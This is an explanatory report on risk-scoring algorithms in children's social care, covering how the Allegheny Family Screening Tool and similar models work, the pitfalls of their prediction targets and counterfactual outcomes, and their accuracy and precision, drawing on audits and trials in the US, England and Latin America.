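# Automated decision-making in children's social care: harms, transparency and the right of recourse

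## Where do algorithms enter child protection decisions?

Child protection agencies are public bodies that receive and look into reports of abuse and neglect, then support the family, supervise it or ask a court to remove the child. In the United States, the states hold primary responsibility, and some of them, including Pennsylvania, run the work through counties. In England, 153 local authorities (councils) are responsible for children's social care. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026) describes the broadest mission of the American agencies as strengthening families so that children can depend on them. Only some of the children these agencies deal with enter foster care.

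In the last decades of the twentieth century, child protection agencies began using checklists that workers fill in. They added statistical models that run on government records in the 2010s, and AI that drafts case notes in the 2020s. Almost all of these tools inform a decision that a person makes, so how a tool can affect a family depends on the stage of the case at which the worker sees its output.

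### A referral in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania

A case starts with a referral, a report to the agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child or that a child needs help. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, anyone can phone the county or the state hotline, ChildLine, anonymously at any hour. The county's *Reporting Child Abuse or Neglect (younger than 18 years of age)* directs mandated reporters, professionals legally required to report, to an online portal. ChildLine assigns reports of abuse to the counties for investigation. Pennsylvania handles less serious neglect separately, as general protective services.

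The next step is screening, the decision whether to investigate the referral (screen it in) or close it (screen it out). A call screener gathers the information and consults a supervisor. The supervisor reviews any data the county's human services department holds on the child and family, assesses risk and safety, and decides, according to Allegheny County's *Report child abuse & neglect*. If the child is unsafe, a caseworker sets out within two hours.

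The supervisor's discretion does not cover every call. The county investigated all allegations of physical or sexual abuse when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette described the system in *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017). The hard choices concerned matters such as unsafe or unsanitary living conditions, which are difficult for a screener to judge over the phone. Most reports fall outside the abuse category. Pennsylvania received 176,496 general protective services reports in 2024, compared with 41,070 reports of suspected abuse.

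The legal threshold at this stage is low, because nobody has yet tested the allegation. Under a typical rule, set out in Marathon County, Wisconsin's *Reporting & Assessment Process*, staff accept a report if the information in it meets the state's statutory definition of maltreatment. Deadlines for the first visit differ by state. According to the Missouri Department of Social Services' *Responding to a Report*, a worker responds immediately if the report suggests immediate danger and otherwise within 24 hours, unless the report concerns only educational neglect.

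During the investigation a caseworker may speak with the parents, the child, doctors, teachers and child-care providers. Pennsylvania's statute, as published by FindLaw, gives the county 60 days from the report to complete an assessment and decide whether to accept the family for service. It also requires every county to use a state-approved risk assessment process, so counties must assess risk in a structured way whether or not they use a computer model. In an abuse case the investigator also decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. In national statistics, a supported allegation is called "substantiated" and the child is counted as a victim. Many states send milder cases to an "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family and offers services but makes no finding.

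Once the county accepts a family for service, its staff must write a plan for the family within another 60 days. The Congressional Research Service (2024) found that roughly 84 percent of the American children who received services after an agency response in the 2022 federal fiscal year received them in their own homes.

A judge decides whether to remove a child. The county must show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding civil standard, that the child is "dependent", which includes lacking proper parental care or control. But agencies across the United States may place a child they believe to be in immediate danger in a shelter or foster home or with a relative while the investigation and court proceedings continue, as the Kansas Office of the Child Advocate's *How the Child Welfare System Works* explains. In Pennsylvania, a hearing must follow within 72 hours.

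### The same referral in an English local authority

English law defines a referral more widely, as a request for children's social care services for a child who is not currently in need. The police made 28 percent of referrals in the year to March 2025 and schools 21 percent, according to the Department for Education's *Children in need* (2025). National guidance gives a social worker one working day to decide what happens next. Councils closed only 6.5 percent of referrals without an assessment. But many councils now divert weaker cases to other services before they count as referrals, so these statistics don't cover all screening in England.

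A social worker then assesses the child, usually within 45 working days, to decide whether the child is "in need" under section 17 of the Children Act 1989. A child is in need if they are unlikely to reach or maintain a reasonable standard of health or development without help. A child in need may receive a support plan, which the parents can decline.

The process becomes more coercive when the council has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The council must then make enquiries under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, normally after a discussion with the police and health services. If the enquiries confirm the concern and the child remains at risk, the council convenes a child protection conference within 15 working days. There, the professionals involved decide whether to put the child on a child protection plan, usually with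 the parents present.

A court can make a care order only if a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because parental care falls below what one could reasonably expect or because the child is beyond parental control. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which is lower than Pennsylvania's, and the law limits proceedings to 26 weeks. Police can take a child into protection for up to 72 hours without a court, and a court can grant an emergency order for eight days. According to the Department for Education's *Children looked after in England including adoptions* (2026), 56 percent of children who started to be looked after by a council in the year to March 2026 did so under a voluntary agreement, and 33 percent did so under a care order.

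The government is changing parts of this sequence under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. Its implementation plan, *Delivering the children's social care reset*, covers early help and support for family networks, and includes work on the data systems that any new tool would run on.

### How many families for each child removed

The latest American figures on maltreatment cover the federal fiscal year ending September 2024. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog analysis of the federal report, describes the system as a funnel. Agencies received about 4.37 million referrals and screened in 47.1 percent. One referral can name several children. The policy site Legis1, citing Congressional Research Service figures, reports that the allegations involved 7.7 million children and that about 3 million children received an investigation or other response. Agencies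 found 532,228 of them to be victims. *The AFCARS Dashboard*, the Children's Bureau's federal foster care count, shows 172,600 entries to care that year and 175,008 the year after.

For England, the best match is the year to March 2025, when 32,310 children started to be looked after. The entries in the table exclude the 6,980 who were unaccompanied asylum-seeking children, who come into care because they have no parent in the country.

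| Stage | US, year to September 2024 | Per child entering care | England, year to March 2025 | Per child entering care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 4,365,000 | 25 | 632,830 | 25 |
| Assessments of need | no equivalent count | – | 648,830 | 26 |
| Child protection investigations | about 3,000,000 children | 17 | 230,590 enquiries | 9 |
| Finding of maltreatment (US) or conference (England) | 532,228 children | 3 | 72,100 conferences | 3 |
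| Entries to care | 172,600 children | 1 | 25,330 children | 1 |

American agencies look into about 17 children for each one who enters foster care. English councils open about nine section 47 enquiries and complete about 26 assessments for each child who enters care. These ratios compare yearly totals and do not follow the same children through the system. Some children enter care for reasons other than a referral that year, and the American count of entries for 2024 omits Washington State. The federal maltreatment data also omit Pennsylvania's general protective services reports, which make up about four-fifths of that state's total. These limitations do not change the basic finding that most families who are investigated keep their children.

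English councils now carry out more section 47 enquiries for each child protection conference. The number of conferences was nearly half the number of enquiries in 2013 but only 31 percent of it in 2025. In the United States, the share of referrals screened in fell from 57.6 percent in 2017 to 47.1 percent in 2024.

### Why agencies want help with the decision

The most obvious reason for using algorithms is the number of cases. In *More than 600 child protection investigations carried out by councils every day*, the Local Government Association, which represents English councils, used that figure to ask for more money in the national Budget. In England, 22.6 percent of referrals concern a child who had already been referred within the previous 12 months, and a busy worker may have little time to read what happened before.

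Agencies also worry that the outcome of a call depends on who answers it. Published rates vary widely between American states, which investigated between 12.0 children per 1,000 (Hawaii) and 90.4 (West Virginia), and found between 1.2 victims per 1,000 (New Jersey) and 15.4 (Maine). Child Welfare Monitor attributes much of the gap in victim rates to differing definitions, standards of evidence and screening practices. These figures don't show how often two screeners in the same office would disagree about the same call, which is the inconsistency a checklist or score could reduce. The same analysis cites research suggesting that investigators' decisions to substantiate a report are often inaccurate, even after a visit, and that a report alone predicts later reports almost as well as a substantiated one.

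The deaths of children already known to services carry the most political weight. An estimated 1,770 American children died from abuse and neglect in 2024, according to NCJTC's *Child Abuse in the United States*, an infographic drawn from the federal report, although changes in how states count these deaths make the trend unreliable. Reviews after a death often find that several agencies each had part of the relevant information. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child welfare and community norms* argues for this reason for "birth match", an automatic check of new births against criminal and child protection records. It cites a baby whose father already had a conviction for child abuse, and notes that only five states had such a policy in 2022. The article also concedes the limit of the idea. Linking records helps only when officials lack information, and the article presents the death of four-year-old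 Rykelan Brown, who died from a beating by his father two months after leaving a foster home to live with him, as one in which officials knew of a parent's violent history and disregarded it.

### Four kinds of tool

Checklists filled in by workers are the oldest kind of algorithm in child protection and are still common. Kentucky screens its calls with the intake tool from Structured Decision Making, a family of such instruments used in many states. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, sets out the tool's steps: pre-screening, possible automatic screen-out, the allegations, a preliminary decision, consultation, a final decision, and a response time. The intake tool applies criteria, while a companion risk assessment adds up points for items such as earlier reports. In both, the worker can see every item,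 and the result depends on the worker's answers. The memorandum lists common critiques of Kentucky's intake process, including a failure to link repeated reports and neglect screening that does not distinguish neglect from poverty.

Predictive risk models automate the linking of past records and use them to estimate how likely a future event is for a child or family. The records are administrative data, such as benefits, health, school and police files, which public bodies keep for their own work. Developers train the model to predict a target, which is a recorded event such as removal from home within two years. They use the target as a proxy for harm to the child, which no database records directly. The worker sees a risk score, given as a number or category. Allegheny County has shown its screeners a risk score since 2016, through the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

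Detection rate and precision measure how well such a model sorts children. Suppose it scores 1,000 children, of whom 100 will later enter care, and flags 200. If 60 of the flagged children enter care, the detection rate is 60 percent (60 of the 100 who enter care) and the precision is 30 percent (60 of the 200 flagged). The other 140 flagged children do not enter care. Far fewer children are removed from home than are referred, so even a useful model can be wrong about most of the children it flags.

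Algorithms are also used later, after an agency has taken on a family. Software scans the agency's open cases and flags some for a second look by a supervisor or specialist reviewer. The best-known American example is Rapid Safety Feedback, which the non-profit Eckerd developed in Hillsborough County, Florida, after a series of child deaths there.

Social workers increasingly use generative AI to draft paperwork. Magic Notes, made by the British company Beam, transcribes social workers' conversations with families and drafts the record for English councils. It gives no score, but later decision-makers use the case file it helps to write as evidence.

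### Decision support and automated decisions

Agencies describe nearly all of these products as decision support, meaning that a person considers the output before deciding. A solely automated decision would take effect without anyone considering it, for example if software closed every referral below a certain score. Agencies have good reasons to keep a person involved. Child protection statutes give agencies and courts the duty to decide, and administrative records don't include what a caller has just described or what a caseworker saw during a home visit. European data protection law also requires special safeguards for significant decisions made solely by software.

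The label describes a procedure, though, and gives little indication of how much the score influences decisions. If supervisors almost never override the score's recommendation, the software settles most cases in practice, whereas if they override it constantly, it has little effect. Only records of what workers did with the scores can show which is happening in a given office.

The distinction also affects what a family can challenge, because the letter or court petition comes from an official and may not mention the score. The explanation that matters to a parent is why their family received its particular score. In an audit, someone independent systematically studies the data, behaviour or effects of the whole system and documents the findings. Recourse is a family's means of learning about a score, correcting it, having the decision reconsidered and obtaining a remedy.

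## How is a family's risk score calculated?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a good example of how developers build a risk score, because Allegheny County has published its methods and its list of predictors. The county invited proposals for such tools in 2014. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team it chose, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. Design, technology and the first evaluations cost $1,185,424, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Screeners began using the tool in August 2016.

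### The call and the linked records

The software scores both abuse reports and general protective services reports. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), two of whom built the tool, explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that screeners use the score only for general protective services reports, because the county must investigate every abuse report. General protective services reports, which cover truancy and parents' drug use as well as neglect, made up about 82 percent of referrals after the tool's introduction, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), so the score can affect most referrals.

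The screener records the caller's account, checks it against official data and adds anyone else in the household. The screener then looks up each name in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation, publicly funded mental health care and other services. Staff generate the score with one click in the case management system, and must do so before they finalise the screening decision. The tool scores every child in the household, including those the caller did not describe as victims.

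The linking is imperfect because the Data Warehouse sometimes holds one person under two identity numbers. Matching software looks for likely duplicates but misses some, and the score then leaves out the records under the second number. Pennsylvania requires the county to delete an unfounded report after one year and 120 days, while founded reports remain for at least five years. Until a report is deleted, it can count towards the score whether or not an investigator substantiated it. The county does not use the tool if it holds only basic details, such as age, sex and address, for everyone on the referral.

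### Predictors and weights

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report for the tool's second version, lists all the predictors that carry weight. The developers started with 451 variables, and the fitted model kept 126. Many count recent contact with the agency, such as referrals about the child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, or earlier stays in foster care. Others record how many months a parent spent in the county jail, whether anyone has been on juvenile probation, what the current caller alleges, and whether the call came in the morning. Birth records supply the mother's age, education and marital status, and whether she smoked before pregnancy.

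The software builds separate variables for the child, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other children on the referral. A parent who is also the alleged perpetrator appears in both roles, so one spell in jail can enter the calculation twice. The county left race out because including it did not improve accuracy, though the county acknowledges that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, correlate with race. The report lists the predictors but not their weights, which the county provides on request.

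The first version of the tool used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. The model multiplies each predictor *x* by a weight *b*, adds up the results and converts the total *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In an invented example, a child's total of −1.5 gives a probability of 18 percent. If another recent referral adds 0.5 to the total, the probability rises to 27 percent. Developers fit the model by choosing the weights that make its predictions best match what happened to children in past records.

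The second version uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the combined size of the weights. The penalty sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, which reduced the number of variables from 451 to 126. The developers also tried random forest and XGBoost, which each combine hundreds of decision trees. Both performed about as well as LASSO, and the developers chose LASSO partly because a single set of weights is easier to install and check.

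The developers started with 82,211 records from referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014, each for one child on one referral. They kept the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated, fitted the model on 32,224 of them and tested it on the other 13,577. They followed what happened to the children until July 2016. So when the second version came into use in late 2018, its weights reflected referrals at least four years old and removals at least two years old.

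### From a probability to a rule

The software ranks a child's predicted probability of removal against other children's and assigns a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering five percent of the records. Screeners see the score but not the probability. A score of 20 means that the child's probability is in the top five percent. In the test data, about 55 percent of referrals with that score led to a removal within two years, so even the highest score does not mean that removal is nearly certain.

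The referral then gets the highest score of any child on it. Larger families are therefore more likely to get a high score, because each additional child could have one. This also helps explain why the top category contains a larger share of referrals than of children. The top three scores cover 15 percent of the children's records, but 24 percent of referrals met the high-risk rule in the 2019 methodology report.

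The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the more recent rules in a review of research on its tool. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to screening the referral in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software defaults to screening the referral out. Supervisors can override both. For all other referrals, the screener sees the number and no recommendation. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score.

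These cut-offs are policy choices that the county can change without refitting the model. In 2019 the low-risk rule required a score of 10 or less and no child under 12, and only 4 percent of referrals met it. Under the newer rule, the default is not to investigate a referral about a seven-year-old with a score of 12.

### What changed between versions

The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance of removal within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a new referral within two years if it did not. The screener saw the highest score. In an example from Vaithianathan and colleagues, the older of two siblings scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw 15. If the tool had used only the removal scores, the screener would have seen 12.

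| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In use | August 2016 to November 2018 | From late 2018 |
| Target | Removal if screened in, and re-referral if screened out | Court-ordered removal |
| Method | Logistic regression | LASSO |
| Records dropped | – | Public benefits and most details of mental health and addiction care |
| Records added | – | Birth records and the current allegations |
| Rule for high scores | Mandatory screen-in, which a supervisor could override | High-risk protocol, with screen-in as the default |

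The developers dropped the re-referral model for several reasons. A high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same issue. Racial disproportion was also greatest at the referral stage, so a model of future referrals tended to over-represent Black children. Screeners found the high-scoring calls less convincing, and a comparison with hospital records suggested that the re-referral score added nothing to the removal score.

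The county dropped public benefits records from the model because the data had changed since the developers built the first version. The model still includes information about poverty through a local poverty rate and the new birth records, which show whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery.

The county's 2024 review plots Version 3 scores for referrals from July 2019 onwards. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) lists court records among the data sources for the version in use at the time.

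The tool is still in use in 2026. The county's current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense as a support for screeners and supervisors, and defines the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's 2024 review, however, defines the target as a removal ordered by a judge. A parent who read only the web page would not learn that the model predicts an action by the authorities.

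### Why the model predicts removal

According to Child Welfare Monitor, the designers wanted screeners to consider a child's risk of future harm as well as whether a call met the current definition of maltreatment. But the clearest records of harm, such as deaths, are too rare for a model to predict well. Substantiated abuse is more common but depends on an agency investigator's finding.

The county answers in its FAQ that removal is "reasonably independent" of the child welfare agency. A judge makes the decision, and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. Removal also fits the purpose of screening better than re-referral does, because it usually indicates a serious safety problem.

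The independence is only partial, because a judge rules on the cases the agency brings, largely on evidence its investigators have gathered. A family the county never investigates is unlikely to appear before that judge. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge as "valid" the concern that models like theirs may predict how the system will respond to a family rather than the underlying risk to the child.

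Critics argue that this problem affects both the records a model uses and the outcomes it predicts. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites researchers who argue that heavy surveillance and arbitrary decisions become embedded in tools such as Allegheny's. If two families are in similar difficulty, but one relies on public clinics and the other pays for private care, the model will have more records on the first family, and more officials might report it. If officials also remove children from such families more readily, the model will predict those removals accurately and give similar families higher scores in future. Virginia Eubanks makes a related argument in *Automating Inequality*, which *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) summarises as the claim that such tools oversample the poor.

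Another objection is that child welfare algorithms focus on a family's deficits because their purpose is to predict the risk of maltreatment, according to research reviewed in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). A grandmother who takes the children every weekend may make them much safer, but she will affect the score only through any government records about her.

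The developers tested their target against information from outside the agency by linking referrals to records from the children's hospital that treats most of the county's children. The odds of a hospital visit for any injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals, and the odds for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high. They used cancer as a comparison because abuse does not cause it. The odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, with a margin of error from 0.95 to 1.61, and they concluded that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

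The injury figures are good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's own habits. The cancer comparison is weaker than the developers suggest, because its margin of error includes the figure for abusive injury, and the ratio for cancer was a statistically significant 1.68 among children who were not Black. High scores may therefore partly identify children who are in poorer health or who visit hospital more. Injuries are also an indirect test of a tool that screeners use mainly on reports of neglect.

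### The outcome nobody observes

Even if the target measured harm perfectly, the county's records would show only one of two possible outcomes for each child, because the county either investigates a referral or does not. When it investigates, nobody can see what would have happened to the child if it had done nothing. Statisticians call this missing outcome a counterfactual.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline to predict whether someone would refer the child again within six months. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) reports the averages from those data. The county screened in about half the calls. The estimated chance of re-referral was 0.30 if the county screened a call out and 0.20 if it screened the call in. The recorded rate was 0.25.

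Imagine 1,000 such calls, with the investigated half similar on average to the other half. Of the 500 that the county closes, 150 lead to another referral. Of the 500 that it investigates, 100 do. The records therefore show 250 re-referrals, a risk of 25 percent. If the county had closed all 1,000 calls, there would have been 300. A model fitted to the recorded outcomes estimates the average risk at 25 percent, although the risk without an investigation is 30 percent. In general:

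recorded risk = risk without investigation − (share investigated × reduction in risk from investigation)

Here that is 0.30 − (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.25.

The error is largest for the families whom the agency investigates most often and helps most. An error of five percentage points for every family would matter little, because it would not change their ranking. The invented figures below show how an uneven error can reverse the ranking.

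| | Risk without investigation | Share investigated | Reduction from investigation | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 10% | 10 points | 29% |
| Group B | 40% | 90% | 20 points | 22% |

Children in group B are in more danger if the county does nothing, and they gain more from an investigation. But a model that predicts recorded outcomes would rank them below group A, and a screener who followed the ranking would begin closing their cases.

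Coston and colleagues found this pattern in the Allegheny data. They built one model from all the recorded outcomes and another that estimated the risk if the county screened the call out. The first model rated more cases as high-risk in the screened-out group than in the groups that the county had investigated, served or placed in care. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, the first would have missed nearly 50 percent of the cases in which the county later placed the child outside the home, and the second would have missed 27 percent. Both were research models, so these figures do not describe the county's own tool.

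To estimate the risk without investigation, Coston and colleagues fitted their second model only to calls that the county had screened out. This works if the data include everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the later outcome. The researchers consider this assumption plausible because their data included the allegations and the workers' own ratings of risk and danger, but no one can test it. Suppose screeners investigate when they hear panic in a caller's voice, which the data don't record. The screened-out calls would then be less risky than investigated calls with the same recorded data, and a model fitted to them would still understate the risk for the families the county investigated.

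The Allegheny tool has a related limitation. Its removal model uses only investigated cases because, as Coston and colleagues point out, removal can be observed only after an investigation. The model therefore estimates what is likely to happen if the county investigates, but the screener also needs to know what will happen if it does not. The re-referral model in the tool's first version did address what would happen if the county screened out a call, but the developers came to distrust the outcome it predicted. Successful help can also distort the removal model, because a family that received good support and kept its children counts as a case without a removal, which lowers the scores of similar families.

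Analysts who use AI to build such models can easily repeat the mistake. Zhang and Coston asked 11 large language models, AI systems that generate text and code, to write a program predicting re-referral from synthetic hotline records. When they gave no guidance on method, none of the 169 usable answers from models tested in August 2026 estimated the risk if screened out. Of 150 answers from newer models tested in September, 34 did so, and another 86 mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not correct for it in the code. When the researchers explained in ordinary language how the predictions would be used and that an investigation might protect a child, all the newer models' answers used a suitable method.

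### High risk and the benefit of an investigation

Even a perfect estimate of risk would not show whether an investigation would help. Suppose an investigation would reduce one family's risk from 60 to 55 percent and another's from 30 to 10 percent. A risk score would rank the first family higher, although the second family's risk would fall by four times as many percentage points. The Allegheny averages suggest that about ten investigations prevent one re-referral, but they do not show which families benefit.

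Child protection agencies have a reason to put the riskiest cases first. Coston and colleagues note that the system must respond whenever there is significant suspicion that a child is in present or impending danger. An agency could hardly ignore such a child, even if its services rarely work for similar families. This argument is strongest for children in immediate danger and weaker for a report of a dirty home with a high score based mostly on old records, where a visit is largely meant to offer help.

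Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers should treat a predictive model as part of an intervention and measure its effect on decisions and outcomes. They write that accurate predictions do not guarantee better results, and cite a study suggesting that Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on students' success. Predicting who will benefit does not easily solve this problem either. In an earlier trial, researchers gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

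## How accurate are the scores?

Developers usually summarise a model's accuracy in one number, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the share of other children whom the model wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen child who later had the predicted event was given a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025) defines it this way for models of violent behaviour. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

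Published AUCs for the Allegheny tool differ. *Better Together?* (2025), which covers a field trial in another American county, cites an internal Allegheny report that gives 0.72, while *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* gives 0.78. They may come from different versions of the tool or different test data. For comparison, a review cited in *Man and machine* (2026) found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for the risk tools that courts use before trial.

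### Why a good ranking can produce mostly wrong flags

The AUC does not depend on how common the event is, because each comparison uses one child who had the event and one who did not. Precision does depend on it:

precision = (detection rate × share of children who have the event) / share of children flagged

If the predicted event is rare, a small error rate among the many children who will never experience it produces more wrong flags than right ones. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives approximate figures for a model with an AUC of 0.70. About 70 percent of its flags are correct if half of the people scored experience the event, 25 percent if one in ten does, and 10 percent if three in 100 do.

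The same effect appeared in real models of Austrian benefit uptake, where the model with the higher AUC was much more likely to be wrong about a person it flagged. *Predicting the uptake of long-term care allowance in Austria* used healthcare records to predict who would start receiving the allowance. Only 0.74 percent of people did so within a month. The one-month model had an AUC of 0.82, but at a cut-off that detected 80 percent of new recipients, only 1.7 percent of the people it flagged were new recipients. Over a full year, 8.5 percent of people started receiving the allowance. The one-year model had a lower AUC, about 0.75, but at the same detection rate about 14 percent of the people it flagged were new recipients.

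A high detection rate can also mislead, because a model that flags everyone detects every case. In the study of Medicaid claims, the model for identifying abuse and neglect among children aged ten and under detected 98.5 percent of cases, but it also flagged about 90 percent of the other children. Its AUC was only 0.62.

An agency therefore needs to know both the detection rate and the precision at the cut-off its staff will use. Some studies also test models on just the part of the curve that matters in practice. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* compared models that predict out-of-home placement across the whole curve, then only at cut-offs that wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of children, because the existing method already classed about 12 percent of children as higher risk.

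### A national alert system in Latin America

The most detailed example of these problems in child protection comes from a 2019–2020 audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. The institutions that commissioned it received the report in March 2020 and never published it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gave the first public account of the findings in July 2026, without naming the country.

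The system covers 3.9 million children. It uses 280 variables about the child, parents, siblings, household and surroundings, drawn from seven administrative sources, including the census and education, criminal and child protection records. Each month it produces a priority list for childhood offices in pilot municipalities and suggests an alert for every child whose estimated risk is in the top 5 percent.

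The score estimates a child's risk of entering a child protection programme that involves separation from the family. Officials describe it more broadly, as the child's risk of vulnerability. The auditors found that the developers had considered five possible outcomes to predict and chosen this one because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe violations of their rights without entering such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them.

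The developers reported an AUC of 0.94. About three in 1,000 children have the target event, and the model detected 73 percent of these cases at the cut-off for alerts. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report the precision, but their figures allow an estimate. The table applies these figures to 100,000 children.

| | Enter a separation programme | Do not enter one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
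| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Precision is 219 out of 5,000, or about 4 percent. This assumes that the system flags exactly 5 percent of children, that the auditors measured the 73 percent detection rate at that cut-off, and that both this rate and the rate of three in 1,000 hold for the children the system scores each month.

The estimate is better than it looks, because even a perfect model could not exceed a precision of 6 percent. The rule flags 5,000 children, and at most 300 of them could enter a separation programme. A random list of 5,000 would include about 15 of those 300. A flagged child has about a one in 23 chance of entering a programme, compared with about one in 1,200 for a child who is not flagged. The model therefore narrows the search a great deal, but most of the children it flags will not enter a programme.

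Whether 4 percent is good enough depends on what officials do with the list. If they offer flagged families a nursery place, most of those wrongly flagged lose little, and some may need the place for reasons the target does not capture. A flag that led straight to an investigation would be much harder to justify. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* similarly limits its argument about low precision to decisions that demand high confidence about an individual, such as preventive detention. It does not rule out prediction for interventions that leave people at liberty.

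The auditors worried more about the 81 children the model missed. A caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" may give low priority to a child without an alert, although the model fails to flag more than a quarter of those who later enter a programme. The auditors recommended showing users the detection rate instead of the AUC. This would correct that misunderstanding, but users would also need the precision to know how much an alert means.

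The AUC of 0.94 is not evidence that the Latin American model is better than Allegheny's, because the two tools rank different groups of children. The Latin American model scores a whole national population, in which most children have little in their records to suggest danger and are easy to rank below a child whose family has a long history with the agency. Allegheny's tool ranks only children whom someone has already reported, which is harder. This difference is a more likely explanation for the high AUC than the one Galdon Clavell and Magaard give, which is that the event is rare. Rarity alone cannot inflate the AUC, for the reason given above.

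### Children the alert model never learned from

The accuracy figures don't cover all the children the system scores every month. The developers left out 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, when they trained and tested the model.

The model also gives large weights to some characteristics that hardly occur in its training data. About 0.3 percent of children have a record of substance abuse by the mother, and almost none have a record of a mother's mental disability. With so few examples, the model cannot reliably estimate how much either matters. The auditors advised removing these variables and handling such cases through explicit rules, with places reserved for these children.

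The audit then compared how often the model predicted high risk for different groups. The ratios below show one group's rate relative to another's. Where the auditors published a separate figure for each group, the ratio is one figure divided by the other.

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Ages 14 to 17 compared with ages 0 to 3 | 2.3 |
| Citizens compared with foreign children | 1.62 |
| Indigenous compared with non-indigenous children | 1.3 |
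| Information about the mother present compared with absent | 2.2 |
| Information about the father present compared with absent | 0.35 |
| Relative previously in the child protection agency compared with none | almost 9 |

The developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model, but the difference appeared anyway. Many migrant children lack a national identification number, so their low rate of alerts may reflect missing records rather than lower risk. The model uses 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Scores also rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, which the auditors took as confirmation that the system detects poverty in practice.

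These ratios do not show how much of each difference is due to error. Teenagers might enter separation programmes more often than infants, in which case an accurate model would flag them more often. To find out, the auditors would have to compare detection rates and precision between groups, and they recommended that kind of analysis. When the government announced the model, Eticas publicly warned that it would detect poverty, so Eticas already had a view before the audit. Outsiders cannot check its figures because the full report is unpublished.

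### Trials in four English councils

England's best-known test gave a more negative result. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body, spent 18 months building models with data from four councils, in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results, which first appeared in September 2020. The models predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a child whose case the council had closed would return within 12 months and then go on to a child protection plan or into care. Seven of the outcomes each occurred in between 2 and 7 percent of cases, and the eighth occurred in 17 percent.

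The researchers judged the models by average precision because the outcomes were rare. This measure averages a model's precision as the cut-off moves down the ranking to include more of the children at risk. They set the threshold for success at 0.65 before they began, which they considered lower than a council should require in practice. None of the 24 models reached it. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers called this an "easy win" because the score mostly reflected children who were plainly not at risk.

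On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. Adding the text of social workers' reports improved some models and worsened others. Michael Sanders, who led the research body, suggested that changes in staff and working methods make old case notes an unreliable guide to new ones. Data from more cases might have improved just over half of the models, but older records were unlikely to help.

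The second of these error figures, which is easy to misread, describes only the children whom the models flagged, and these were a small group. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a campaign page, instead states that the best model wrongly flagged three out of five children who did not need help. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 children are at risk. A model that finds one in five of them finds 10. If six in ten of its flags are wrong, it flags 25 children in all, including 15 of the 950 who are not at risk, which is fewer than one in 60.

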